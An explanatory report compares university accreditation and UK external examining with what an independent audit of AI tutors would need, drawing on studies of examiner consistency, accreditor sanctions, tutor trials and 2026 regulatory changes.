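# Independent audit of AI tutors: what university accreditation and external examining can and cannot offer

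## What would an independent check of an AI tutor have to establish?

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to teach a student through conversation. The student types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the tutor replies with an explanation, a hint or a question of its own. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA) at Stanford, separates the AI that students learn from into general-purpose chatbots, which often serve as homework helpers or answer engines, and tools that developers build around learning goals and course material.

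Universities have long let outsiders check their teaching. An accreditor reviews a whole institution or programme against published standards and can withdraw its approval. *The UK Quality Code for Higher Education* (2024), from the UK's Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), makes engagement with external review and accreditation one of its principles. An external examiner, a role that exists mainly in the UK and Ireland, is an academic from another university who reviews a sample of marked student work and reports on its standard. The custom is almost 200 years old, according to *External Examining Principles* (2022), from the UK Standing Committee for Quality Assessment (UKSCQA). It depends largely on universities' own commitment, since England's regulator does not specifically require them to have external examiners.

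An AI tutor moves part of the teaching to the company that sells it, the vendor. The vendor usually holds the stored conversations and test results, and may rent the language model from another company. Knowing what needs to be checked helps in judging whether an accreditor or an examiner could check it.

### How many students use AI tutors

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI in some way. While preparing assessed work, 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept, which is tutoring by any ordinary definition. Only 38% said their institution provided AI tools, up from 23% in 2025 and 9% in 2024. Students most often named ChatGPT as the tool provided, but the survey could not establish whether their universities paid for it or merely allowed the free version.

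American figures show how little of this use happens through the course itself. Instructure, which owns the course platform Canvas, counted the outside tools that 19.5 million US higher education users accessed through the platform between September 2025 and April 2026. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the most widely adopted dedicated AI tool, Google's Gemini, reached 87,788 of them at 211 institutions, or fewer than one user in 200. The publisher McGraw Hill's tools reached over 11 million. The count excludes chatbots that students open in another browser tab, which is presumably where most of the use happens.

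Schools are in a similar position. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that four in five US students use AI for schoolwork while half of schools have no policy on it. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use has levelled off over the past year. England is trying to move faster with tutors made for the classroom. In the press release *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the UK government planned for up to eight companies to begin testing in schools in summer 2026, with the potential to reach 450,000 pupils a year.

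### One exchange, and who holds its parts

A student in an introductory programming course might ask an AI tutor why her loop, which should add up a list of numbers, always leaves out the last one. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a university tutor that could handle such a question, which would go through more steps than the student sees in the chat window.

The web page in her browser shows the task, a simple programming environment and the chat. When she presses send, the page passes on her question and, depending on a setting, the task description and her code so far. A server program called the Prompt Manager then adds to or restructures this input. The tutor also draws on course material through retrieval-augmented generation. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) describes how this works in a similar tool. Developers first index the teaching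 materials in a database. When a student asks a question, the software converts it into a numerical representation of its meaning and copies the best-matching passages into the text that the model receives.

The resulting bundle goes over the internet to OpenAI's model, along with standing instructions that a student would not normally see. Whoever runs the tutor also sets options such as the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies between attempts. The reply then appears on the student's page, perhaps as a question about where her loop stops.

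All of this together is the deployed system, the tutor as students meet it. The underlying model is one component, and with other instructions or other course material the same model can make a quite different tutor. When a university buys a tutor instead of building one, the parts typically end up in these hands:

| Part | Its role in the exchange | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) | Generates the reply | Model company |
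| Instructions, settings and filters | Shape what the model receives and what the student gets back | Vendor |
| Course material | Supplies passages for the reply | University, with a copy in the vendor's system |
| Interface | Collects the question and displays the reply | Vendor |
| Logs (stored conversations) | Preserve the exchange | Vendor, possibly the model company too |
| Marks and enrolment records | Show who she is and how she did later | University |
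| The question, the code and what she took from the answer | Start and end the exchange | Student |

The company that sells a tutor and the company that supplies its model can be separate. The programming tutor, for example, depends on a model that its developers reach through OpenAI. An auditor of such a tutor might need consent from both companies. A university can avoid most of this problem by running the tutor itself. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a tutor that runs on campus hardware, cites passages from the student's own course, and tells the student when it can find no supporting passage. An auditor of that tutor would need consent from far fewer outside parties.

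### Four claims an auditor might test

Vendors tend to promise several things at once. An auditor has to take them apart, because evidence for one can be worthless for another:

1. The tutor's replies are correct, and they teach well.
2. Students who use the tutor learn more than they otherwise would.
3. The tutor treats different groups of students fairly.
4. The system that somebody tested is the system that students use.

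A trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools is relevant to most of these. The LearnLM Team at Google and the mathematics platform Eedi reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor read every LearnLM message and could rewrite it before the student saw it.

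Tutors identified only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, but they edited or rewrote 926 of them, about a quarter. The most common reason, accounting for 44.3% of the changes, was pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a student had understood the point or run out of patience. Another 19.5% of the changes concerned tone. An auditor using only an answer key would have given the model nearly full marks and missed most of what the tutors were fixing. Even the error count may be too low, since it came from a second look at the messages tutors had changed and may have missed mistakes that a tutor approved the first time.

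Good replies are also weaker evidence of learning than they appear. The LearnLM trial measured learning by whether students could answer the first question of the next unit, on a new topic, without help. After a LearnLM session 66.2% could, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so an advantage is likely, but there may be none. A human was also in charge of every session. NSSA rates the effectiveness of AI tutors that work without a human as "unknown", partly because students may not turn up. In trials across two US school districts, between 40% and 47% of students left to work independently never opened the AI platform, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week.

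An AI tutor can be unfair if some groups of students use it less than others. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from households in the higher social grades used AI to generate text, compared with 51% from the lower ones. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* is about a similar gap in who seeks help. Whether a tutor helps everyone who asks equally well is a separate question, because it could close the gap in use and still explain things worse to students who write in a second language. To test that from real conversations, an auditor has to know which group each student belongs to, but the university usually holds that information while the vendor holds the conversations.

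Of the four claims, the claim that the tested system is the one in use can most easily become false without anyone noticing. Since the trial began, Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models, and the LearnLM team advise anyone who wants to repeat the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. A school that cites the trial today is therefore citing results for a model that it would probably not be buying. Dropping the supervising tutors as well would change the system even more. Smaller changes also matter, such as a vendor rewriting the standing instructions, which can be done in an afternoon without changing the model.

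### Who supplies the evidence

An independent audit is a check of stated claims by people whom the audited party does not control and cannot silence. The LearnLM trial was careful, but it was not an independent audit, because the company that made the model and the company that runs the platform reported the results together.

A pilot in England provided a partly independent check of educational technology. The Department for Education funded an EdTech Evidence Board, and Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) describes the process. A trained panel of outsiders reviewed companies' portfolios against fixed criteria, but the companies chose which evidence to submit. Even so, the pilot found that many firms make claims about their products and that most of these claims are "impossible to substantiate", as Lucas (2026) reported in *Evidence of ed tech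 impact often 'insufficient'*.

In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the EDDS Institute described audits that examined the products more closely. Between September and December 2025, its auditors used documents, technical inspection and walkthroughs to examine ten platforms widely used in UK compulsory education. They compared what the vendors had written with what the systems did, but did not measure learning. Vendors typically showed compliance through policy statements and could not show working controls behind them. EDDS runs an audit programme and argues for more auditing, which is a reason to want its full data. It withheld the vendors' names, citing legal and market sensitivity, so a school cannot tell from the submission whether its own platform was audited.

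### Three things that "internal" can mean

One could argue that the checks used for universities can be applied unchanged to AI tutors. By this reasoning, accreditors and external examiners have always judged universities from the outside, without access to internal processes, and people trust the degrees. An auditor should therefore be able to judge a tutor from its replies, without examining the company's internals.

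The word "internal" is ambiguous because it covers the teacher's reasoning, the records of teaching and assessment, and the institution's procedures. Examiners do lack access to the teacher's reasoning, since they cannot directly observe why a lecturer gave an essay 58 and not 62.

According to QAA's *External Examining*, a guide for examiners and the universities that appoint them, external examiners do not mark, but they view samples of assessed work that should span the degree classes and include fails. They should also get the marking criteria and data on the grades the course awards. If the marking worries them, the university may let them see a larger sample. The guide mentions essays, examination scripts, performances and artefacts as work that examiners view, but it does not mention tutorials. Here an AI tutor could be easier to check than a human one, since its logs preserve the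 teaching word for word for anyone with permission to read them.

Examiners can also see the university's procedures. QAA expects them to know its policies on marking and moderation (checking marks for consistency) and to comment on whether assessment follows the regulations. Many sit on the examination board. Accreditors assess the institution as a whole, and much of their work concerns its procedures. So although these outside checks work without the teacher's reasoning, they have always had access to records and procedures.

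Each sense has a counterpart in an AI tutor. The teacher's reasoning corresponds to the model's weights and the calculations behind a reply, which specialists can at least partly inspect if the model company lets them. The records correspond to the logs and the evaluation data, meaning the test questions, usage records and results on which the vendor bases its claims. The procedures correspond to how the vendor tests a new version, decides to release it and handles complaints. How much an auditor can check depends on which of these the vendor withholds. If a company keeps its weights private but opens its logs and release tests to outsiders, an auditor would have roughly the access an external examiner already has. An auditor given only a login to the finished product would have much less than any examiner gets.

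The answer may differ from vendor to vendor, and public money does not guarantee openness. For the English schools programme, Find Tender's procurement notice *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026) gives suppliers the intellectual property in any prototype tutor and adds that it "will not be widely shared". A supplier could still own a prototype while giving up control over who reads its conversations. Vendors may also have few procedures to disclose. In several of the ten audits, EDDS found vendors unable to produce a completed data protection assessment or evidence of cybersecurity testing, and governance of the AI features was often underdeveloped or missing.

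## How do external examiners check marking, and how consistent are they?

External examiners have access to marked work and procedures. How much they achieve with it depends on what they can do about a mark they think is wrong, and on whether a second examiner would agree. The rules are fairly clear about their powers, but the evidence on whether examiners agree is more limited and less reassuring.

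### One examining cycle

The university normally chooses its own examiner, usually an academic who teaches the subject elsewhere. On some courses a professional body makes the appointment instead, according to QAA chief executive Vicki Stott in *What external examiners do and why it matters*. The Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015) found from survey data on 602 appointments that universities tend to pick examiners from institutions like their own. Such an examiner knows the kind of course well but is less able to say whether its upper second-class degree (a "2:1", the grade below a first) matches a 2:1 from a very different university.

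The external examiner normally reads and approves drafts of examination papers and other assessed tasks before students take them. This is the best time to catch a bad question, because no student has answered it yet.

The university's own staff mark the students' work and moderate the marks among themselves. The external examiner then receives a sample and checks whether the markers applied the criteria correctly and whether the internal moderation was effective. In their introduction to Bloxham and Price's *External examiners' understanding and use of academic standards* (2014), QAA and the Higher Education Academy explain that examiners use both the university's own standard and the minimum that a national framework sets for UK degrees.

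Suppose an external examiner reads 20 essays from a history module and thinks that one seminar group's marks are about five points too high. If she lowered only the marks she had seen, classmates outside her sample would unfairly keep marks that were just as generous. The usual remedies therefore cover whole groups. The university can send her a larger sample, ask staff to mark the work again, or scale the entire cohort's marks up or down. Bloxham and Price's *External examining: fit for purpose?* (2015) notes that university rules generally still let examiners change an individual student's mark, although the convention is now against doing so.

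The marks then go to a board of examiners, which makes the final decisions with authority delegated by the university's senior academic body. The external examiner is usually a member, so she helps make binding decisions there. Outside that meeting, nearly everything she offers is advice. The university is responsible for the standard of its degrees and may reject her recommendations, although QAA and the Academy expect it to have a reason. QAA's guide to the role is also not regulatory anywhere in the UK.

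After the examination board meets, the external examiner writes a report. Queen Mary University of London's *EE Summary Report 2021-22* describes how the university handles these reports. A central office reads each one and highlights the issues that need a response. If the office asks for a formal response, the subject's examination board has 30 days to reply in writing. Reports and replies feed into the programme's annual review. Queen Mary also appoints an external member to oversee the board that awards the final degrees.

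An examiner with a serious concern can write directly and confidentially to the head of the university. Under the route that QAA and the Academy described in 2014, she could complain to QAA through its concerns scheme once all internal procedures had failed. These are her strongest protections against a university unwilling to listen, but some examiners may not know about them. In the 2015 review, most universities' senior quality officers said they told examiners about the right to approach the head, but a substantial minority of examiners did not confirm this.

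### Twenty-four examiners and twenty pieces of work

All of this assumes that an examiner applies the same standard as others in her subject. Official inquiries had mostly taken that for granted, and Bloxham and Price set out to test it. They recruited 24 experienced examiners from 20 UK universities, six each in chemistry, history, nursing and psychology. The examiners had done the job for an average of eight years.

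A week before the interview, each examiner received five pieces of student work in their subject, all near the border between a 2:1 and a 2:2. Everyone except the chemists also received marking criteria. The examiners did not know which year of the degree the work came from, where the student had studied, how much the module counted or what mark the piece had received.

In the interview, a researcher presented three of the five pieces and asked how two of them resembled each other and differed from the third. The examiner repeated this with other sets of three until they had covered all ten possible sets or time ran out. This method, called a repertory grid, draws out the qualities people use when they judge real work, which may differ from those they would list if asked. The examiner then ranked the pieces on each quality and gave every piece an overall grade. Because the examiners had so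 little context, the researchers ignored the level of the grades and compared only the order in which each examiner placed the five pieces.

Only one of the 20 pieces received the same rank from all six examiners in its subject, who placed it best or joint best. Each of the other 19 received at least three different ranks. Nine pieces were ranked best or joint best by one examiner and worst or joint worst by another.

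If six examiners ranked five pieces at random, without ties, each piece would have a 52% chance of being ranked best by at least one examiner and worst by at least one other. Across 20 pieces, about ten would be ranked both best and worst, compared with nine in the study. The comparison is rough because the study allowed ties, but on this measure the experts did only slightly better than chance.

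The study doesn't establish that external examiners mark at random. Bloxham and Price warn against drawing wider conclusions about consistency within a subject, because the study had few participants and left out context. The pieces of work also came from the same borderline and differed little in quality, so a mark or two could reverse their order. The same examiners might have agreed readily about a clear fail and a clear first. A working examiner also has an easier task, since she sees the mark and the marker's reasons and only has to decide whether they are defensible, though seeing the mark may sway her. The study doesn't show how often a real examiner would miss a badly marked essay, but it suggests that a different examiner might well have raised different objections.

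The interviews help explain why. Examiners agreed most about surface features such as spelling, grammar and citation. When several named the same deeper quality, they often ranked the work differently on it. Even two who gave a piece a similar overall grade frequently disagreed about the strength of its argument. Written criteria therefore did less to align examiners than one might hope, because examiners told to look for "argument" could still disagree about whether they had found it.

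They also disagreed about the job. Bloxham and Price sorted their views into four types:

- Independents apply their own standards on behalf of the discipline.
- National safeguarders check that the university's standards match national ones.
- Process checkers ask whether staff followed the university's assessment procedures.
- Thwarted independents would like to apply their own standards but believe the university wants a process checker.

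Some external examiners called their role "rubber stamping". Bloxham and Price wanted to keep external examiners, preferably to safeguard national standards, but argued that checking procedures alone could not protect those standards. They collected their data only about a year after the QAA introduced new expectations for the role, so some of the confusion about it may have been temporary.

### Does calibration help?

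If examiners differ because they learned their standards separately, judging work together should help. In calibration, examiners first grade the same piece of work alone. They then compare grades, explain their reasons and discuss the piece until they can apply a common standard. Finally, they try out that standard on new work. The 2015 review named the lack of opportunities for calibration as a key cause of variation between examiners.

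Australian accounting academics have made the most direct attempt to make grading more consistent. O'Connell, De Lange and colleagues (2015) ran experimental workshops in which reviewers graded samples of accounting students' work and worked towards a consensus. The workshops reduced the variation between reviewers' grades on two learning outcomes, "application skills" and "judgement", and made the reviewers more confident. A related project for Australia's Office for Learning and Teaching involved 35 accounting academics from 17 institutions, along with professional bodies and practitioners, and developed a process that others could copy.

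*Social moderation, assessment and assuring standards for accounting graduates* (Watty, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports the views of 30 participants in three rounds of calibration, this time on written communication. They felt the process had helped them reach a shared understanding of the standards and design better assessment tasks. These impressions are weaker evidence than O'Connell's comparison of grades, because people can leave a good discussion feeling that they agree and then mark as they did before. The same seven researchers wrote both papers, and both cover only accounting.

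Bloxham and Price (2015), however, reviewed decades of research that found low agreement between university markers, and concluded that markers seem to keep their personal standards even when they have chances to negotiate shared ones with colleagues. The two findings are compatible if ordinary departmental meetings have little effect and structured exercises have more. Even then, the effect of a workshop may not last until the next marking season or carry over from accounting to history.

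The UK's main attempt to spread the practice was the Degree Standards Project, run by Advance HE, a charity that took over the work of the Higher Education Academy. The project developed a training course for external examiners and promoted calibration within subjects. Advance HE's *Leading change external examining* cites an evaluation that an outside research network produced in July 2019, at the end of the project's third year. A reader who commented on Stott's article said that over 4,000 people had taken the course and that some 48 universities and colleges were now delivering it. Attendance figures don't show whether people who took the course agree more than they used to. Testing that requires comparing their grades before and after, as O'Connell and colleagues did. Two other commenters supported the course but said that calibration by subject still needed to spread across the sector.

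An audit of AI tutors would face the same difficulty if it asked teachers to judge whether an explanation was good. A shared checklist would probably not be enough to resolve it.

### What most examiners never get to check

The 2015 review remains the broadest survey of the system. The Higher Education Academy heard from the 602 examiners and from quality officers at 98 of the 159 institutions with degree-awarding powers, and the National Union of Students surveyed 869 students. Among examiners, 88% thought the system was fit for purpose and gave reliable assurance that standards were right, as did 97% of quality officers. Only 13% of examiners had felt pressure "not to rock the boat".

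Yet 43% of the examiners also saw their role as largely process checking, compared with 13% of quality officers. Since 88% of examiners trusted the system on standards, at least three in ten held both views. The review itself noted that research gave much less support than the examiners did to the idea that they keep standards comparable across universities. Their confidence is weak evidence anyway, because an examiner whose standard differs from her colleagues' has no easy way of noticing.

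Even if examiners agreed about every essay, they could miss a second problem, which is that a university can make its degrees easier to get without changing how it marks. Universities use a formula, usually called a degree algorithm, to turn a student's marks into a final degree class. Suppose a student averages 56 in her second year and 62 in her third, and a 2:1 starts at 60. If both years count equally, her final mark is 59 and she gets a 2:2. If the third year counts for three quarters, her final mark is 60.5 and she gets a 2:1. Her essays and their marks are the same either way, so an examiner could find every mark fair without knowing that the formula had changed.

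In the 2015 review, 40% of quality officers reported that their institution had changed these formulas in the previous five years to avoid putting its students at a disadvantage against those at similar institutions. Most said the changes could improve results. The Higher Education Academy warned that such changes were likely to raise degree results over time whether or not students performed better, and that they were largely outside what examiners consider.

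Seven years later, little had changed. For its 2022 review, QAA surveyed 44 institutions and heard from over 170 people at four roundtables. According to Stott, only a third of external examiners had been asked by their institutions to comment on degree algorithms, and conversations with quality staff suggested that many did not think examiners should. The review also found that universities defined the role ambiguously, that examiners applied standards inconsistently, and that many felt badly paid and poorly supported. QAA responded with the principles that UKSCQA published that August.

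In a recent case, the University of Glasgow wrongly told a geography student that he did not have enough credits to graduate, when he should have received a 2:1. *Scotland orders sector-wide assessment review after Glasgow QAA findings* (Dickinson, 2026) reports that two internal examination boards and an external one all missed the mistake. The university investigated after the student died, and the Scottish Funding Council then referred it to QAA's Scottish arm. Reviewers found that the university was using 18 different spreadsheet formats to calculate degree results.

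QAA Scotland's *Scottish Quality Concerns Scheme* (2025) concluded that the arrangements posed a systemic risk to academic standards. Its reviewers saw evidence that the university analysed patterns in external examiners' reports and acted on some issues, but they saw no records showing how many confirmed marks staff had sampled, in which schools, or whether anyone had checked that problems were fixed. They recommended annual checks, including a published summary of what external examiners had raised, with an action and a responsible person for each theme.

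The Funding Council also commissioned a review of all Scottish institutions. When QAA (2026) announced the guide to the review, it said the review should provide assurance beyond existing quality mechanisms. External examining is one of those mechanisms, and it had not caught the Glasgow error.

### The case for keeping examiners

Supporters of external examining value it for more than consistent marking. Stott argues that it provides impartial scrutiny and a challenge to course teams that universities do not always get in other ways, and that audiences abroad see it as an important extra layer of assurance. Examiners often work in UK nations other than their own, Irish institutions draw on the UK's pool of examiners, and professional bodies use examiners' reports in accreditation.

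The claim about challenge is better supported. The 2015 review found few people, in the literature or among its own participants, who doubted that external examiners were useful as additional moderators, as a check on fair procedures and as "critical friends" who pass on good ideas. Two examiners can do all of this even if they would rank the same five essays differently. For example, an examiner can usefully ask why half the class failed question three, whatever her own standard for a 2:1.

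People can trust a check without knowing how well it works. Among students surveyed in 2015, 64% were aware of external examiners but only 9% had seen one of their reports. The Academy concluded that it was hard to claim that examining contributed much to students' confidence in standards. Foreign confidence in UK degrees may be real and valuable, but employers can't infer from it whether two universities mark alike.

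Dave Hitchcock, who directs the history course at Canterbury Christ Church University, defended external examiners in Times Higher Education's *Risk of 'standardisation' as ministers mull progression measures* (2025). He said that they give unbiased advice, and that almost all of them had been "sounding the alarm" in their reports about declining quality and choice in degrees. He is one course director, and the article gives no count of reports. If he is right, examiners are noticing problems but universities can carry on regardless, which suggests that examiners lack power more than judgement.

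### Will England keep the system?

In its October 2025 White Paper, *Post-16 Education and Skills*, the UK government promised to assess the merits of continuing to use external examining in England and to gather evidence on whether it works. It also wanted to know how far rising grades reflect falling standards rather than better teaching or assessment. The Office for Students (OfS), England's regulator, will use the results when it reforms degree-awarding powers. Jacqui Smith, the skills minister, had called the system "inward-focused" and questioned its objectivity and consistency, according to Stott.

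QAA objected mainly to England acting alone. Its director of public affairs, Eve Alcock, told Times Higher Education that this could unravel standards across the UK. Steve Jones, a professor of higher education at Manchester, conceded that the system had flaws but called it "probably the best mechanism we have". Stott proposed a sector-led, UK-wide review of how well universities had put the 2022 principles into practice. She also doubted that reform would do much about grade inflation while most examiners had no say over algorithms, and compared reform to "changing the curtains because the roof is leaking". QAA has a stake in this, since it wrote the principles and would carry out the review, but her point about algorithms is still valid.

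The regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), is more sceptical. Its *Report from the Quality Assessment Committee* (2026), a board paper dated 11 February, credits universities with some progress, for example in publishing statements about their degree results, but says that the substantive concerns from the 2015 review remain. Committee members gave their views on how well the system is working, but the OfS withheld those views from the published version.

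The government has since turned to other ways of judging quality. On 25 June, Smith (2026) wrote to the sector about quality ratings for every institution, fee rises that depend on those ratings, and limits on the growth of some courses whose graduates earn little. Her letter, *Higher education student outcomes and quality*, does not mention external examining. In October the regulator, the Office for Students, was asking for views on how its revised teaching ratings would work in practice (*News, blog and events*). Neither ratings nor earnings data can show whether an essay deserved its mark, though they can reveal a course that serves its students badly.

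AI is now making that harder to judge as well. In November 2026 the OfS told universities that their assessments must measure students' knowledge and skills reliably, and that it could sanction those that fail to meet its requirements (EconoTimes, *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*, 2026). The regulator worries that students can use generative AI to produce high-scoring work that doesn't show whether they have the skills. An external examiner could agree with the mark on such an essay, and with every other examiner in her subject, and still be wrong about what the student can do.

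## How do accreditors check a university and the teaching it buys in?

Accreditors look well beyond the marking that external examiners check and review a university's finances, staffing and admissions. US accreditors also have rules for teaching that a university buys from an outside organisation. Those rules might cover an AI tutor that takes over part of a course, although they don't mention teaching software.

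### One review, from self-study to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, has studied how American accreditors work and whom they penalise. According to its report *Higher Education* (2014), the steps in accreditation vary between accreditors but usually follow the same order.

The university first writes a self-study describing how it performs against the accreditor's standards. The accreditor then picks a committee of volunteers, generally from other institutions it accredits, who read the self-study and visit the campus to check it. The committee writes a confidential report and recommends a decision. The accreditor's board, which includes people from member institutions and from the public, then decides, and the university can appeal. Approval lasts from a few years to ten, after which the university has to apply again.

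Federal law requires an accreditor to have standards in ten areas, including student achievement, curricula, faculty, finances, student support and student complaints. The law leaves the content of the standards to the accreditor, which can let each university define success in student achievement to suit its own mission. In its self-study, a university may therefore be measuring itself against a target it chose itself.

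The visit is the committee's main chance to compare the paperwork with what happens on campus. If a university reports in its self-study that every first-year student has a weekly seminar with a qualified teacher, the committee can ask for timetables and staff records, and ask students whether the seminars take place. What the committee learns depends partly on whom it meets, since a university that selects the students can pick satisfied ones.

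If a university falls short, the accreditor can ask for extra reports or renew its approval for a shorter period. It can also impose a sanction. In 2014 the accreditors that cover most public and non-profit universities used these definitions:

- A warning means that the university fails at least one standard.
- Probation means the same, but signals serious concern about how far it falls short.
- A show-cause order tells the university to demonstrate why it should keep its accreditation.
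- Termination withdraws the accreditation.

The university then gets time to fix the problems. The Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the August draft of new federal rules for accreditors, allows institutions that teach four-year degrees up to four years. An accreditor can extend that for good cause, or act immediately if it thinks the case warrants it. Four years is reasonable for rebuilding a weak department, but a vendor could replace the model behind an AI tutor several times in that period.

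### Why universities cooperate

Accreditation is formally voluntary, but few universities could do without it, because students can spend federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions. GAO reported that the Department of Education paid out over $136 billion to help more than 14 million students in the 2013 financial year. When an institution loses its accreditation, the Department ends its access to this money.

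A university can reject an external examiner's advice and carry on as before, but it risks losing much of its income if it defies an accreditor. It therefore has a strong reason to hand over documents, admit visitors and answer questions it would prefer to avoid.

The penalty is also so severe that accreditors hesitate to use it. Without federal aid an institution may have to close, which would hurt students who did nothing wrong. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policy makers generally think accreditors terminate schools too rarely, but that terminating one may provoke a strong public reaction in the region.

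A company that sells teaching software is not directly under this pressure, because it has no accreditation to lose. An accreditor can influence the company only through the university that buys from it.

### Do accreditors catch institutions with poor results?

GAO examined every sanction that accreditors reported to the Department between October 2009 and March 2014. It found at least 984 sanctions against 621 schools, about 8% of the total. "Schools" here includes universities, community colleges and vocational colleges. Accreditors placed 328 schools on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66, less than 1% of the total. Forty-five of those 66 had received at least one earlier sanction during the period.

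Accreditors varied widely in strictness. Two sanctioned fewer than 2% of their members, while another sanctioned 41%. Real differences between the institutions could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

GAO then tested whether accreditors were more likely to penalise schools with weaker student outcomes. It combined several outcomes, such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates, into one indicator, and compared the weakest quarter of schools on that indicator with the strongest quarter. On average, the weakest schools were no more likely than the strongest to lose their accreditation or go on probation.

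The average conceals a difference between two kinds of accreditor. Seven regional accreditors each covered one part of the country and had 3,134 member schools, nearly all of them public or non-profit. Eight national accreditors had 3,719 members, 83% of them for-profit, and had traditionally dealt with vocational colleges. The Department of Education stopped recognising accreditors as "regional" in July 2020, but the distinction matters for reading the results:

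| Were schools with weaker results more likely to face termination or probation? | All accreditors | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student outcomes combined | No | Yes | No |
| Loan default rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Graduation rate | No | Yes | No |
| Dropout rate | No | Yes | No |
| Share of students who return for a second year | No | Yes | No |
| Share of borrowers allowed to pause repayment | No | No | No |
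| Financial indicators combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The regional result is slightly weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference on the combined indicator reached only 90% confidence for private schools, compared with 95% for public ones. It is still good evidence that some accreditors penalise institutions where students do badly. The result is a little surprising, because national accreditors often set numerical targets for student results, while regional ones typically let each institution set its own. The reasons accreditors gave may help to explain it. In the 2012 financial year, national accreditors cited finances in 57 terminations and probations and academic quality in 27, while regional accreditors cited finances in 12 and academic quality in 14.

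A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes". Terminations and probations are rare, so a statistical test could miss a modest tendency to penalise weak schools. GAO also left out warnings, and an accreditor may prefer to work quietly with a struggling college rather than penalise it. Graduation rates are a poor guide to community colleges because the official figures omit part-time and returning students. But the results for individual outcomes held when GAO accounted for how many students were poor, older, part-time, Black or Hispanic, so accreditors can't easily argue that the weak schools had students who were harder to teach.

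Accreditors use probation and termination too rarely to cover most weak schools. At most 394 of almost 7,000 schools received either sanction. Even if all 394 had been in the weakest quarter for student results, more than three quarters of the schools in that group would have received neither.

Accreditors of both kinds were much better at overseeing finances. On every measure GAO used, they were more likely to penalise private schools with weak finances than those with stronger ones. They told GAO that academic quality is hard to oversee because it has few accepted numerical indicators, while finances have many. One national accreditor had a full-time financial analyst and a committee of financial experts. An accreditor judging an AI tutor would have even fewer accepted indicators, since nobody has agreed what figures a good tutor should achieve.

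GAO recommended that the Department examine more closely whether accreditors' standards address educational quality. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. It also records that the Department asked Congress to repeal a ban on setting expectations for student achievement when the Department decides which accreditors to recognise.

### What the October 2026 rule changes

On 29 October 2026 the Department of Education finalised new regulations, which take effect on 1 July 2027. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the Department made "no substantive changes" to its August draft, so the draft shows in detail what will change.

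Accreditors will have to look at student results in each programme as well as across the institution. The Department of Education lists the results to assess, as far as they suit the accreditor's own standards:

- scores in licensing examinations
- how many students stay and finish, including how far grades reflect what they learned
- employment and further study
- scores in entrance tests for higher degrees
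- earnings compared with the cost of the programme

The accreditor must have minimum expectations, but the draft doesn't say how high they should be. That may be because the law limits what the Department can prescribe about student achievement.

This addresses part of GAO's criticism, and it should make it harder for a college with dismal results to pass because its paperwork is good. It would do little to expose a bad AI tutor in a single course. If an economics lecturer replaced good seminars with poor software, few students would drop out of university over it, and their salaries five years later would reflect dozens of other courses. The item about grades is the most relevant, but an accreditor would need evidence other than the grades to check it against.

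The review itself may also change. Penn Hill Group's *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), a consultancy's memo comparing the old rules with the new, explains that accreditors would no longer have to use peer review or require a self-study, though they could keep both. They would still have to make at least one on-site visit. They would also need a structured way for students and staff to raise concerns, such as interviews with randomly selected panels. This would reduce the risk of a visiting committee hearing only from people the university had picked.

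The new rule will make it easier for new accreditors to gain federal recognition. At present an organisation must have been accrediting for two years before it can apply. Under the new rule it will need standards, procedures and at least one applicant, and it must have accredited at least one institution or programme before recognition takes effect. It will lose recognition if, after two years, nobody is relying on its approval to take part in a federal programme. Nicholas Kent, the Department of Education's senior official for higher education, called the accreditation market "stagnant for far too long" in a Department announcement, and expects competition to improve it.

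The new rule also makes it easier to change accreditor. Currently, a university needs a reasonable cause and the Department's approval in advance, and it generally can't switch if it has been on probation or faced a similar sanction in the past two years. The new rule removes the advance approval and lets a university switch unless the Department finds that the university is, for example, evading oversight. Penn Hill Group notes that the university must tell the public, its students and recent graduates within ten days.

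The danger is that institutions will shop around for a lenient accreditor. The Department of Education says that when it last loosened the rules, in 2019, it thought colleges with poor results might do this, but that few institutions have changed accreditor since. This is only mildly reassuring, because for at least part of that time a university needed permission to leave, and one under sanction could rarely get it. From July, a university that disliked its accreditor's questions about AI teaching would have more accreditors to choose from.

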